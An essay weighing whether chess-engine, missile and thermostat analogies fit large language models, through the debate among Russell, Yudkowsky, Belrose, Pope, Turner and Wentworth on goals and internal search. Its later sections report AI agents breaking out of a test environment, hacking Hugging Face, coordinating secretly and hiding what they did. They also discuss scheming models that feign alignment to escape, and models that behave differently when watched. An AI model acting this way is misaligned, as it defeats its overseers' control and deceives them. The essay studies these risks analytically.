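# Whether optimizer analogies fit large language models

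## What the comparison says, and how the two kinds of machine work

Writers who warn about advanced artificial intelligence often compare it to simpler machines, such as a chess engine that wins games, a guided missile that hits a moving target, or a thermostat that keeps a house warm. Hardly anyone thinks these devices feel anything, yet each brings about a particular result and keeps doing so when circumstances change. They have become the stock examples in arguments about AI risk because writers can use them to answer the common objection that a computer has no desires and so could never set out to harm anybody.

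Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come from a different line of engineering and start out as predictors of text. Some researchers, including Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, object that predicting text is not pursuing a goal, so the chess engine is a poor guide to what a language model will do. That objection is hard to judge without knowing what each machine does when it runs, because people use words like "goal" and "optimize" for several different mechanisms.

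### The argument from machines that feel nothing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a compact version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). In his example, someone asks an analyst whether a program threatens humanity. The analyst reads the code and predicts that the program will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan that defeats its opponent. The analyst then learns that running the code also creates a form of consciousness. Russell holds that this should not change the prediction, because the analyst based it on the code. On this view, people should worry about competence.

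The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes the same point, using a heat-seeking missile to answer the claim that machines can't have goals. The missile has a goal in the narrow sense that "it is trying to hit the target" is the simplest explanation of how it flies, and a goal in that sense is enough to make it deadly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "want" in this narrow, behaviourist sense in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that when they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, regardless of what, if anything, it feels. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on the blog Computational Complexity, interprets the book in much the same way, as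 saying that AI has no desires of its own but that people can reason about it as though it did.

In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that today's AIs are probably not conscious, though they say they grow less certain every year. They also guess that a superintelligence would not need to be conscious, just as a submarine moves through water without swimming like a person and a robot arm works without blood. They say that nothing in the book depends on these guesses.

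One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nothing can steer reliably towards a result without feeling something. A thermostat is one, and hardly anybody in the dispute thinks it is conscious. But the example does not show whether any given AI system steers towards results, by what mechanism, or how far it would go. Critics and defenders of the comparison disagree on these points.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the argument to a more recent worry, situational awareness, which is a model's ability to report facts about itself and to recognize, for instance, that it is being tested. An unconscious system would still be dangerous if it could tell when people were watching and behaved differently when they weren't. Researchers therefore measure this ability without trying to determine whether the model has experiences.

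Not everyone agrees that consciousness is quite so irrelevant. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that provably non-conscious AI would lower certain risks. An AI with good grounds for believing that it feels nothing would have less reason to mind being shut down. It would also have no reason to see itself as a utility monster, a being with such a great capacity for well-being that a utilitarian should favour it over everyone else. An AI that did see itself that way could conclude that killing all humans was morally correct. The paper grants that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to aim at what people intend, would remain. The argument challenges Russell less than it seems to, because he adds experience to a fixed program, while the 2026 proposal changes what the system believes about itself, which will change its behaviour whether or not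 it feels anything.

### Where the examples came from

*The Birth of Cybernetics* traces part of the story to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would use an enemy aircraft's track to predict where it would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state of things and the intended one.

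This led to a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, deliberately leaving aside the object's inner structure. They considered only some machines purposeful. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, for example. A clock has no purpose in their scheme because its movement heads for no particular final state, and neither does a gun, because anyone can fire it at random.

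The thermostat became a familiar example in philosophy largely because of John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that he did this partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. He also said the thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and does not believe that it believes anything. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs talk of beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he thought such talk most useful for systems whose structure people understand very incompletely. Language models are a good example of such systems.

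After watching Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel, Wiener warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Russell made this warning central to his case. In the usual way of building AI, which he calls the standard model, people supply an objective and the machine finds the actions that achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that a highly competent machine and human beings who cannot write down their preferences completely are enough for a catastrophe, even if the machine never becomes conscious and invents its own objectives.

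### Thermostats and missiles

With its dial at 70°F, McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room falls to 69, turns it off when the room reaches 71, and in between leaves it as it is. The device only compares a reading with a set point and flips a switch, and it doesn't have to store the temperature as a number. *The Road to Wanting*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplements, describes the simplest kind of thermostat, which uses two thin strips of different metals welded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the joined strip bends, and at a certain curvature it trips the switch.

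A thermostat does not predict what heating will do to the room or compare heating with other actions. It also cannot detect that heating has failed to change the temperature reading, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. McCarthy had a similar failure at home. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether one of the thermostats had a false belief. Neither did. A controller had sent a command to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. The system could not represent that its command had failed, so it could not work around the failure or report it, and McCarthy had to call a plumber.

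A thermostat's simple rule heats a room about as well as any schedule could, so testing thousands of heating schedules would hardly help.

A homing missile also runs a loop, but its target moves. A sensor detects the direction of the target's heat or light. The guidance system calculates the error, which is the angle between that direction and the missile's heading, and the fins turn the missile to reduce it. The loop repeats many times a second. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error.

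How strongly to correct is a delicate matter. Suppose that on each pass the missile turns by $k$ times the error $e$. The error on the next pass is then

$$e' = (1-k)\,e.$$

With $k = 0.5$, an error of 10 degrees falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With $k = 2.5$, the missile overshoots and the errors run 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75, until the target is out of view. This simplified version ignores the target's movement and the time the fins need. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the second pattern in an imaginary machine that chases a moving light. They thought it strikingly like the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

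Some feedback devices also predict. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, and Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that servomechanisms of both sorts already existed in 1943. If a target crosses at 300 metres per second and the missile needs about four seconds to reach it, a predictive missile aims 1,200 metres ahead. This requires a small model of the world, but only one multiplication. The missile's computer makes a single forecast and steers towards the predicted point, without comparing several possible flights and picking the best.

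Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, puts guided missiles mostly in the same class as thermostats. In *Selection vs Control*, he allows that missiles may use simple world-models to track a target, but he expects any planning in them to use explicit formulae, and adds that he isn't sure about actual missiles. He calls what thermostats and missiles do control, and distinguishes it from selection. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates the difference. A heat-seeking missile keeps turning towards more heat, with no guarantee of reaching the target. Someone using selection would instead have a device that could teleport them to any point in space and back, and would try points until one contained the target.

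### The chess engine

A chess engine has no teleporter, but it has the rules of chess, and with these it can work out what a move would lead to without playing it. Take a position in which the engine can make two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The engine scores every resulting position from its own side, in units of roughly one pawn:

- after move A, the replies lead to positions worth +3 or −1;
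- after move B, the replies lead to positions worth +1 or +0.5.

A competent opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the engine. Move A is therefore worth −1 and move B is worth +0.5, and the engine plays B. It passes up the +3, the best position anywhere in the tree, because the opponent would never allow it. In symbols, with $s(m,r)$ for the score after move $m$ and reply $r$, the engine plays

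$$m^* = \arg\max_{m}\ \min_{r}\ s(m,r).$$

The choice between A and B depends on the assumption about the opponent. Against someone who replied at random, A would be the better move, because it would be worth +1 on average and B only +0.75.

Practical engines do this on a very large scale. They can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and use a scoring function to estimate which side is ahead. They also skip branches that cannot change the answer. For example, if an engine has already valued B at +0.5 and then finds the −1 reply to A, it can drop A without looking at the other reply. Russell names efficient exploration as the key issue in this whole family of algorithms, which includes route-finders for satellite navigation and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

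Of the three stock examples, only the chess engine compares possible futures. A thermostat responds to the present reading, and a missile forecasts one future at most. All three may serve equally well against the claim that machines can't steer without feeling, but only the chess engine fits an argument that pictures AI as a machine that considers everything it might do and takes whatever works best.

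Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against confusing a system that searches with the process that built it. IBM's engineers wanted to beat Kasparov for scientific fame and promotion within the company, while Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves to steer the game. It would be a mistake to think that Deep Blue wanted fame for its engineers, or that the engineers searched the game tree themselves. The same mistake is easy to make with language models, where a training process builds the model and the model then writes the text.

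### Optimizer, objective and argmax

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition in wide use. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. In the small chess tree, the objective function is the expected worth of a position in pawns.

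The argmax is the option with the highest score. If three plans score 2, 5 and 3, the maximum is 5 and the argmax is the second plan. An argmax searcher examines the options and takes the one with the highest score. An optimizer in the 2019 sense only has to look for options that score well.

Under this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on whether its behaviour makes some quantity large. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search. Its designer did the searching, through the space of things that might hold water in. By this standard the chess engine is an optimizer, but the thermostat and a missile that flies by formula are not.

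Behaviour alone is also a poor test because an observer can assign an objective to anything. A brick perfectly achieves the objective of doing what that brick does, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Hubinger and colleagues call it a reasonable assumption that an objective inferred from behaviour is more informative when the system searches internally, because search pushes the output systematically in one direction. Their 2019 definition is strict, but they say it is unclear whether the search it requires is either necessary or sufficient for the coherent and unsafe pursuit of an objective that ultimately worries them.

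Machine learning involves at least one optimizer, the learning algorithm. Numbers called parameters determine what a neural network does, and the learning algorithm searches for parameter values that score well on the training objective. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer itself. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs generally is not, but a network could in principle learn to run its own planning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned model of that kind a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). Its objective may differ from the training objective.

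Other writers use the words more loosely. Russell counts a thermostat as an agent because it perceives and acts, and Demski treats control as one of two kinds of optimization. *Selection vs Control* even describes plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated goals with no apparent representation of a target. These looser uses aren't wrong, but a sentence like "AI systems are optimizers" can be true in the loose sense and false in the strict one.

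The difference matters to the argument about risk because the alarming predictions apply mainly to one end of a range. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes this range in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It runs from a thermostat to a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure given its beliefs about the world. A utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, potentially every resource there is. Between the two ends are a thermostat that also works the windows and, much further along, a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. No physical system can be a full utility maximizer, because that would take more computation than any machine could perform.

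Grace argues that a system only modestly far along this range can still push quite hard towards some outcome. Her example is a robot that tidies a house using a vast number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The reflexes could produce a tidy house fairly consistently. But no process inside the robot searches for ways to make the house tidy, so Grace would not expect it to discover strange new ones, or to cope reliably with a house unlike those it was designed for.

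Yudkowsky and Soares agree that there is a range but draw a different lesson from it. They describe the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre's experiment with a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, and comes back out to fetch the cricket. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, by his account forty times. A wasp from another colony of the same species did better by abandoning the routine after two or three rounds and taking the cricket straight in. Similarly, a driver with a map can plan a new route, which a driver who has only memorized a list of turns cannot do. Because each small addition of foresight helps, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the pressure for useful performance to move a system along the range step by step. Grace sees economic pressure in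 both directions, since customers also like systems that stay predictable. The outcome is largely an empirical matter and depends on how people build and train the systems.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Given "The cat sat on the", a simplified model might assign 0.6 to "mat", 0.3 to "sofa" and 0.1 to "floor". A real model also spreads some probability over many thousands of other tokens.

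The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The learning algorithm gives the network text written by people, hides the next word, and adjusts the parameters so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next word was "floor" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30; if it was "mat", at 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. The optimizer in this process searches through settings of the network, and its objective is accurate prediction. What the finished network computes when it runs is a separate question.

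To write, the software around the network samples a word, meaning that it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Here, it would draw "sofa" three times in ten. It adds the word to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network and draws again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely word approaches 1.

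At this last setting, the language model always picks the most probable next word. This is an argmax in a sense, but over the words in the vocabulary rather than over outcomes in the world. Suppose the text so far is the record of a chess game between two beginners. The most likely next move is the one a beginner would make, quite possibly a blunder, and in that case the model writes the blunder. A chess engine in the same position would also use an argmax, but it would search for the move with the best consequences on the board.

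Choosing the most likely word at each step does not always produce the most likely text. For example, if "mat" has a probability of 0.6 and its most likely continuation has a probability of 0.4, the best two-word sequence starting with "mat" has a probability of 0.24. If "sofa" has a probability of 0.3 and its most likely continuation has 0.9, the best sequence starting with "sofa" has a probability of 0.27. Choosing word by word would select "mat" and miss the more likely sequence. Some decoding methods keep several partial sentences as candidates to find such sequences. These methods are searches in the full sense, but they search for probable text. The network may also look ahead internally when it computes its probabilities, but the sampling procedure is not evidence that it does.

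A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. In the simplest form, people write examples of good answers and the model learns to predict them by the same method as in pretraining. In another form, people mark the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict these preferences, and developers use its predictions to score new answers.

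In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be the network that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks a sum or runs tests on software. If the model writes four solutions and one passes the tests, training makes that sort of solution more likely and the others less likely. In Russell's textbook description, an RL system receives a reward function and learns a policy, a rule for picking the next action, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A language model's policy is its set of probabilities for the next word. Researchers agree that training pushes towards higher reward, but they dispute whether it turns the model into a maximizer of anything.

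Reasoning models are language models trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They still run the same loop, sampling one word after another. But everything the model has written goes back in as input, so it can propose an approach, find an error in it ten lines later, and try another. The written reasoning serves as working memory, which a model that has to answer immediately lacks.

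A scaffold is ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, a memory and repeated turns. When the model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A model in a scaffold can take a long series of actions and respond to the result of each, which is why people call the combination an agent. Like the thermostat, it has a feedback loop, and what happens in the loop depends on the text the model writes.

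A scaffold can also contain an explicit search. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that prompts a language model for a number of possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. This system clearly fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it has candidates, a score for each, and a rule that picks the best. The language model only supplies the candidates, while a few lines of code outside it do the search. Belrose and Pope doubt that such a system would pursue low odds of a lawsuit in creative or dangerous ways, however many plans it compared. They expect it to find plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery.

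## The critics' case that predicting text is not pursuing a goal

Belrose and Pope's doubts about the hospital planner rest on a more general objection, which Pope had already made in 2023 in response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. In the interview, Yudkowsky said that AI was almost certain to end humanity. He also offered a guess, which he called wild and unreliable, that a system trained very hard to predict people might come to like tiny things that met its definition of a human being and were much easier to predict than real ones. Pope replied that GPT models (OpenAI's language models, of which GPT-4 was then the latest) predict human text without wanting to predict it.

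Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. He and Turner had developed shard theory, a theory of how values form in people and how a similar process might form them in AI systems. Turner had once shared most of Yudkowsky's worldview. In an August 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he recalled that in late 2021 he had put the chance of doom at 80 or 85% if anyone built artificial general intelligence. He began to reconsider in early 2022, when Pope, a researcher at his university, sent him some very ambitious documents. Turner found them far-fetched, but the more he looked, the more he thought Pope had found real confusions.

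### Doing and wanting

Pope draws a comparison with water. In a loose sense, a body of water is highly optimized for low gravitational potential energy, since it runs downhill, fills the lowest places and settles flat. But a lake doesn't dig out its own bed, even though that would lower its energy further.

Pope in effect asks whether language models want low prediction error, in Yudkowsky and Soares's behaviourist sense of "want", and he thinks they don't. This is a fair test because it doesn't depend on whether the models are conscious.

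If a model wanted to predict well and could help choose the text for its future training, it should ask for something like one word repeated forever. On such text it might give each next word a probability of 0.99, for a penalty of only 0.01 per word. Pope reports that when a prompt tells models they have this kind of influence, they do not simply choose the most predictable text. Their choice depends on the prompt, and they seem to play whatever part it gives them, such as an AI or a person with a say over the training data.

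He does not report the number of trials, and a model might pass up the opportunity for ordinary reasons, such as treating the situation as fiction. Still, repeating one word is an easy plan to think of. If pretraining had given GPT-4 a strong and general goal of low error, people who asked it this sort of question should have seen at least some sign of it.

Pope also argues from human behavior. The brain constantly learns to predict what the eyes will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make those predictions more accurate. After readers objected, he conceded that this overclaims a bit. The brain's reward system takes some measures of the brain's own activity as inputs, and a person who keeps having bad experiences in unpredictable places may come to dislike unpredictability for its own sake. He still thought that few people care much about the long-run accuracy of their visual predictions,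 which seems right. In both of his exceptions, reward turns a by-product of training into something the person wants, and pretraining on text involves no reward of that kind.

### The argument set out

Belrose and Pope's 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, supplies much of what Pope's short passage leaves out. Together they give an argument that runs roughly like this:

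1. Pretraining changes a network's parameters so that it predicts human text more accurately.
2. A network can predict accurately without representing accuracy as something to achieve, let alone looking for new ways to achieve it.
3. A network that kept a goal in one place and all-purpose machinery for achieving goals in another would have to learn a great deal that its actual task doesn't need, so training is unlikely to produce one.
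4. Much human text records people pursuing goals, and a good predictor of that text will write as those people would.
5. So when a language model appears to pursue a goal, the best explanation is that it has learned patterns of behaviour from its data. There is no reason to expect a further goal behind the patterns, which the model would pursue by means nobody showed it.

Three claims are packed into this, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others:

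- Training a system on an objective does not give the system that objective.
- A language model does not search for the action with the best outcome.
- Talk of a model's goals only summarizes how it behaves.

A convenient label for the claim about search would be "a language model is not an argmax searcher," though Belrose and Pope don't use that phrase in their essay.

A chess engine differs from this picture most clearly in its use of search, since it plays by examining moves and choosing the best one. The claim about training hardly applies to a traditional engine, because programmers wrote the objective into its code and the engine didn't have to learn it. Newer engines learn their scoring function from games, but programmers still write the search that uses the scores.

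The claim about goal-talk also fits a game-playing engine badly, because anyone who reads the code can point to the objective and change it. If a programmer changes only the rule for choosing moves, so that the engine takes the lowest-valued move instead of the highest, it will use all its skill to lose. A thermostat's objective can also be changed, by turning the dial, although a thermostat does no search.

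Even with a chess engine, spectators are summarizing when they say it is trying to win. The engine maximizes an estimate of how good its position is, which is close to the goal of winning but not the same. For example, it will take a pawn if the checkmate that this allows lies just beyond its search depth.

### What training leaves behind

Yudkowsky accepts most of the claim about training. In the same podcast interview, he complained that developers optimize for one thing on the outside and get a different thing on the inside. His main example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who want ice cream. So the two sides agree that training a system on prediction need not make it value prediction. Yudkowsky expects it to develop other goals that nobody chose and that are hard to foresee, whereas Pope expects tendencies that resemble whatever the training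 reinforced.

Pope thinks the ice cream example misdescribes what happened. Ancestors who ate food rich in sugar, fat and salt had more children, so evolution favoured brains with circuits that reward eating such food. When a modern person tries ice cream, these circuits fire and make the person more inclined to seek it out again. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up the learning process, but it did not specify anyone's preferences, which each person learns afresh. In machine learning, the genome corresponds to the training code, and the connections in a person's brain correspond to the network's parameters.

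On this account, a hunter who wanted gazelle meat and a city-dweller who wants ice cream are two separate learners with similar learning rules but different experiences, so it is no surprise that they came to like different things. The worry about AI concerns a single trained system that meets a new situation, and Pope says that evolution offers no example of this. The only lesson he takes from the ice cream example is that a learner tends to repeat the sort of thing that brought it reward.

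That is a good objection to treating evolution as a direct model of AI training. But it doesn't fully support Pope's conclusion, because his own story ends with someone who wants ice cream and will look for another shop if the first is shut. A learning process can therefore produce wants, and we can't infer from a system's training objective what the system wants, or that it wants nothing. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that there is a similar gap between reward and what a system trained on it pursues. The behaviour Pope reports is better evidence about pretrained models, since the models had an easy chance to lower their error and didn't take it.

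### The goal slot

Belrose and Pope were mainly attacking an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to escape or gain power. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, had argued in a report that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them, while a system that does well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. In that sense there are "more" possible schemers, so by this argument, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

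They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They cite an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them give wrong answers for the remaining pairs. Yet networks trained this way do add numbers they have never seen, so training evidently does not pick at random from the functions that fit.

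Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, agreed that counting functions in this way is invalid, but said that his own arguments had concerned parameter settings, or a formal measure that favours simpler hypotheses. Turner replied that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do that count either. The exchange leaves the probability of scheming quite open, and neither side's argument shows whether a model has a goal separate from its behaviour.

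A defender of the counting argument might treat goals as special. Suppose a model has what Carlsmith called a goal slot, and a "goal-achieving engine" that smoothly redirects itself to the new goal when the slot's contents change. Then the goal explains the behaviour, and it makes some sense to ask how many goals could have filled the slot. Carlsmith was describing a picture used in some analyses of schemers, and Belrose and Pope call the underlying view goal realism. They hold the opposite view, which they call goal reductionism. On this view, the model learns a large collection of habits that different contexts set off, and people may then find it handy to sum up the collection by naming a goal.

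The critics' main argument against a goal slot, a component that could hold any goal, is that specialization is more efficient. They take this argument from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. A system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might matter for another. It also can't take shortcuts that work only for the present one. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts.

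Millidge's point is that learning to reach every possible goal is a waste if only one goal is ever needed. In a town with 1,000 road junctions, a driver who only ever goes to the station can get there from anywhere by memorizing one turn for each of the other 999 junctions. A driver who might have to go to any junction would need to memorize 999,000 turns, and the extra 998,001 are wasted if the station is the only place anyone wants to go.

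A driver who has to go everywhere in a town needn't memorize every route. A map might show 2,000 stretches of road, and the driver can use it to search for each route as needed. This takes more thinking on each trip but far less memory. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made a related point in reply to Belrose and Pope. He thinks general-purpose search can emerge for the same reason that networks generalize at all, which is that it compresses the solutions to many problems into something small. He added that training a system as a whole can still produce separate parts, just as evolution worked on whole organisms and they turned out very modular.

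A language model is more like the driver who might have to go anywhere, because the people whose text it learns from have countless aims and users give it new ones every day. The efficiency argument therefore seems strong for a system with one narrow job but much weaker for a general assistant, which might save effort by learning reusable machinery for pursuing whatever aim the text calls for. Such machinery still wouldn't amount to a goal of the model's own. If the model had a slot for a goal, its contents would change with the prompt, much as Pope found that a model's choice of training data changed with the prompt.

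Wentworth tentatively doubted that search saves space in current kinds of network, and he expected most of the danger to come from future systems with significantly different designs. He also noted that a language model can write out the sort of search that people do when they think aloud, though the results were poor in early 2024.

Belrose answered that much talk of internal search is too vague to assess. He suspected that search inside a network would almost always be benign, and that a system could grab power and resources to achieve some result without any internal search. Wentworth agreed with the second point. If Belrose is right, showing that a language model runs no internal search would rule out the chess engine's mechanism, but not every other way of getting the chess engine's results. Conversely, Belrose and Pope use the hospital planner to argue that an explicit objective inside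 a system need not describe what the whole system does.

Another reply to the critics holds even if they are right about the model's internals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) imagines a future agent, built around a language model, that starts out helpful, honest and ethical, with no optimizer hidden in its parameters. Because the agent reasons at length to solve hard problems, it may also reason about its own goals and come to interpret them differently. This could happen without a separate component that stores a goal, and habits learned from human text might even encourage it, since people often reflect on what they want.

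### Whether goals are only summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism with a puzzle about frogs from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same meals, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor thought the frog must really have one target or the other, and he counted selection's failure to settle which against Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope instead conclude that the frog has no perfectly precise inner target, and that selection only needed to produce an animal that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. They think training has the same task, which is easier than instilling a precise target.

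An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, shows both the strength and the limits of the critics' case. The researchers used RL to train a system to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, they found that the system had learned to go right instead. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. This is encouraging for Belrose and Pope, because the fix took only a little more data about behaviour, and nobody had to find and repair an inner goal. But "collect the coin" and "go right" described the system's behaviour equally well during the original training, and only "go right" predicted what it did once the coin was moved.

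Goal reductionism predicts a model's apparent goals from the behaviour in its training data, but that behaviour may illustrate many conflicting goals. The two authors list as open questions which patterns a model will follow in unfamiliar situations, and how the patterns affect what it does over a long period inside an agent. These are among the questions that people worried about AI most want answered.

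Wentworth objected that reductionism in general doesn't imply reductionism about behaviour. Someone can hold that goals are nothing more than physical facts and still identify them with a mechanism inside the system. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where they argue that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible scenario, because a difference that never affected behaviour in any scenario would have no practical consequences.

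The footnote sounds reasonable, but "some possible scenario" is very broad. Two models could behave alike in every test anyone runs and differ on the one occasion when it mattered. In principle a complete account of their behaviour would reveal the difference, but nobody will ever have one, and looking at the mechanism might be the quicker way to find it. So one can accept the footnote and still have good reason to look for goals inside the network.

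Wentworth concluded that the case against goal realism is probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, and that most of Belrose and Pope's arguments don't bear strongly on either claim. His exemption for humans is understandable. As Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, observed in a related dispute with Pope and Belrose, a person can have a secret desire for years and never act on it, so a summary of their behaviour would leave it out. Wentworth also said that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning behaviourism, which explains people through observable behaviour alone, and he expected those reasons to apply to language models too. Belrose doubted that the reasons were good, and thought the case for behaviourism was much stronger for AI anyway, because the training equations directly raise the probability of some actions and lower the probability of others.

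Belrose is right about what the equations do. But they work by changing parameters, and a change that makes a correct answer more likely may also strengthen whatever internal process produced that answer. Whether that process contains anything like a goal depends on the particular network. If Wentworth is right to treat language models and humans differently, a realist about human goals can be a reductionist about GPT-4's goals, and might have to change their mind about a later system built or trained differently.

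### Which systems the critics had in mind

Pope was writing about GPT-4 and its predecessors, which had learned mostly by prediction and then gone through comparatively little RL. In their February 2024 essay, Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Turner stated the limits of his argument most carefully. In a 2024 memo that draws on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. He found it implausible that developers could scale up networks, apply pretraining and a light dose of RL from human preferences, and end up with a schemer. He said he was not offering a positive argument that alignment is easy. The first worry he listed was people using scaffolds to turn models into agents and then giving them large projects.

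Another researcher asked Turner about a different training method, in which developers spend an extremely long time training an AI that reasons deeply, rewarding it for results in many environments, until it learns to pursue particular outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. He said that people who train for agency might well get it, and that it might be broad in scope, but he didn't think disaster would obviously follow by default.

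Belrose has been less willing to accept such a limit. She and her co-author had argued in an earlier essay that AI is easy to control. Byrnes asked them to disavow the essay if the most powerful future systems turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way from the language models of the day. Belrose, speaking only for herself, flatly denied that their arguments depended on future AI resembling a language model. She thought the arguments would hold as long as developers align a system by adjusting its parameters directly. But her reply defends a claim about control, and a training method that gives developers strong control over a system can still produce one that pursues goals. Her reply therefore does not extend the argument about prediction to agents trained on results.

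Pope argued in an October 2023 debate, before reasoning models existed, that alignment was basically already solved. Shapira re-released the debate in 2026 in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*.

Turner sounds much more worried in his more recent statements, which are about the newer systems. He resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon. In August he told Shapira that he put the chance of doom at 25%, but also that technical alignment had gone "pretty awesome" and that Yudkowsky had been wrong about some of it. By October, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilization at roughly one in three. He described the figure as intuitive and still called trustworthy AI a solvable scientific problem. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* presents the estimate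 more starkly and adds that Turner thinks researchers do not know how to reliably embed priorities in AI systems.

Turner's later statements about AI agents are consistent with his argument about prediction, because in 2024 he had set aside systems that developers train to act autonomously. By 2026, companies were deploying such agents widely. In NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he says that agents are going rogue and hacking into real businesses without anyone asking them to. He was referring to an incident in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a major AI platform. Investigators found that these agents belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had coordinated in secret, and that many had tried to hide what they had done.

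The incident doesn't show what the models computed internally, so it can't establish whether they searched for the best outcome or followed learned patterns. But Pope's test was whether a system takes creative opportunities that nobody set up for it. Water fails that test, and on his evidence GPT-4 also failed it when it had the chance to make its own training text easier to predict. Agents that break out of a test environment and then hide the evidence come much closer to passing.

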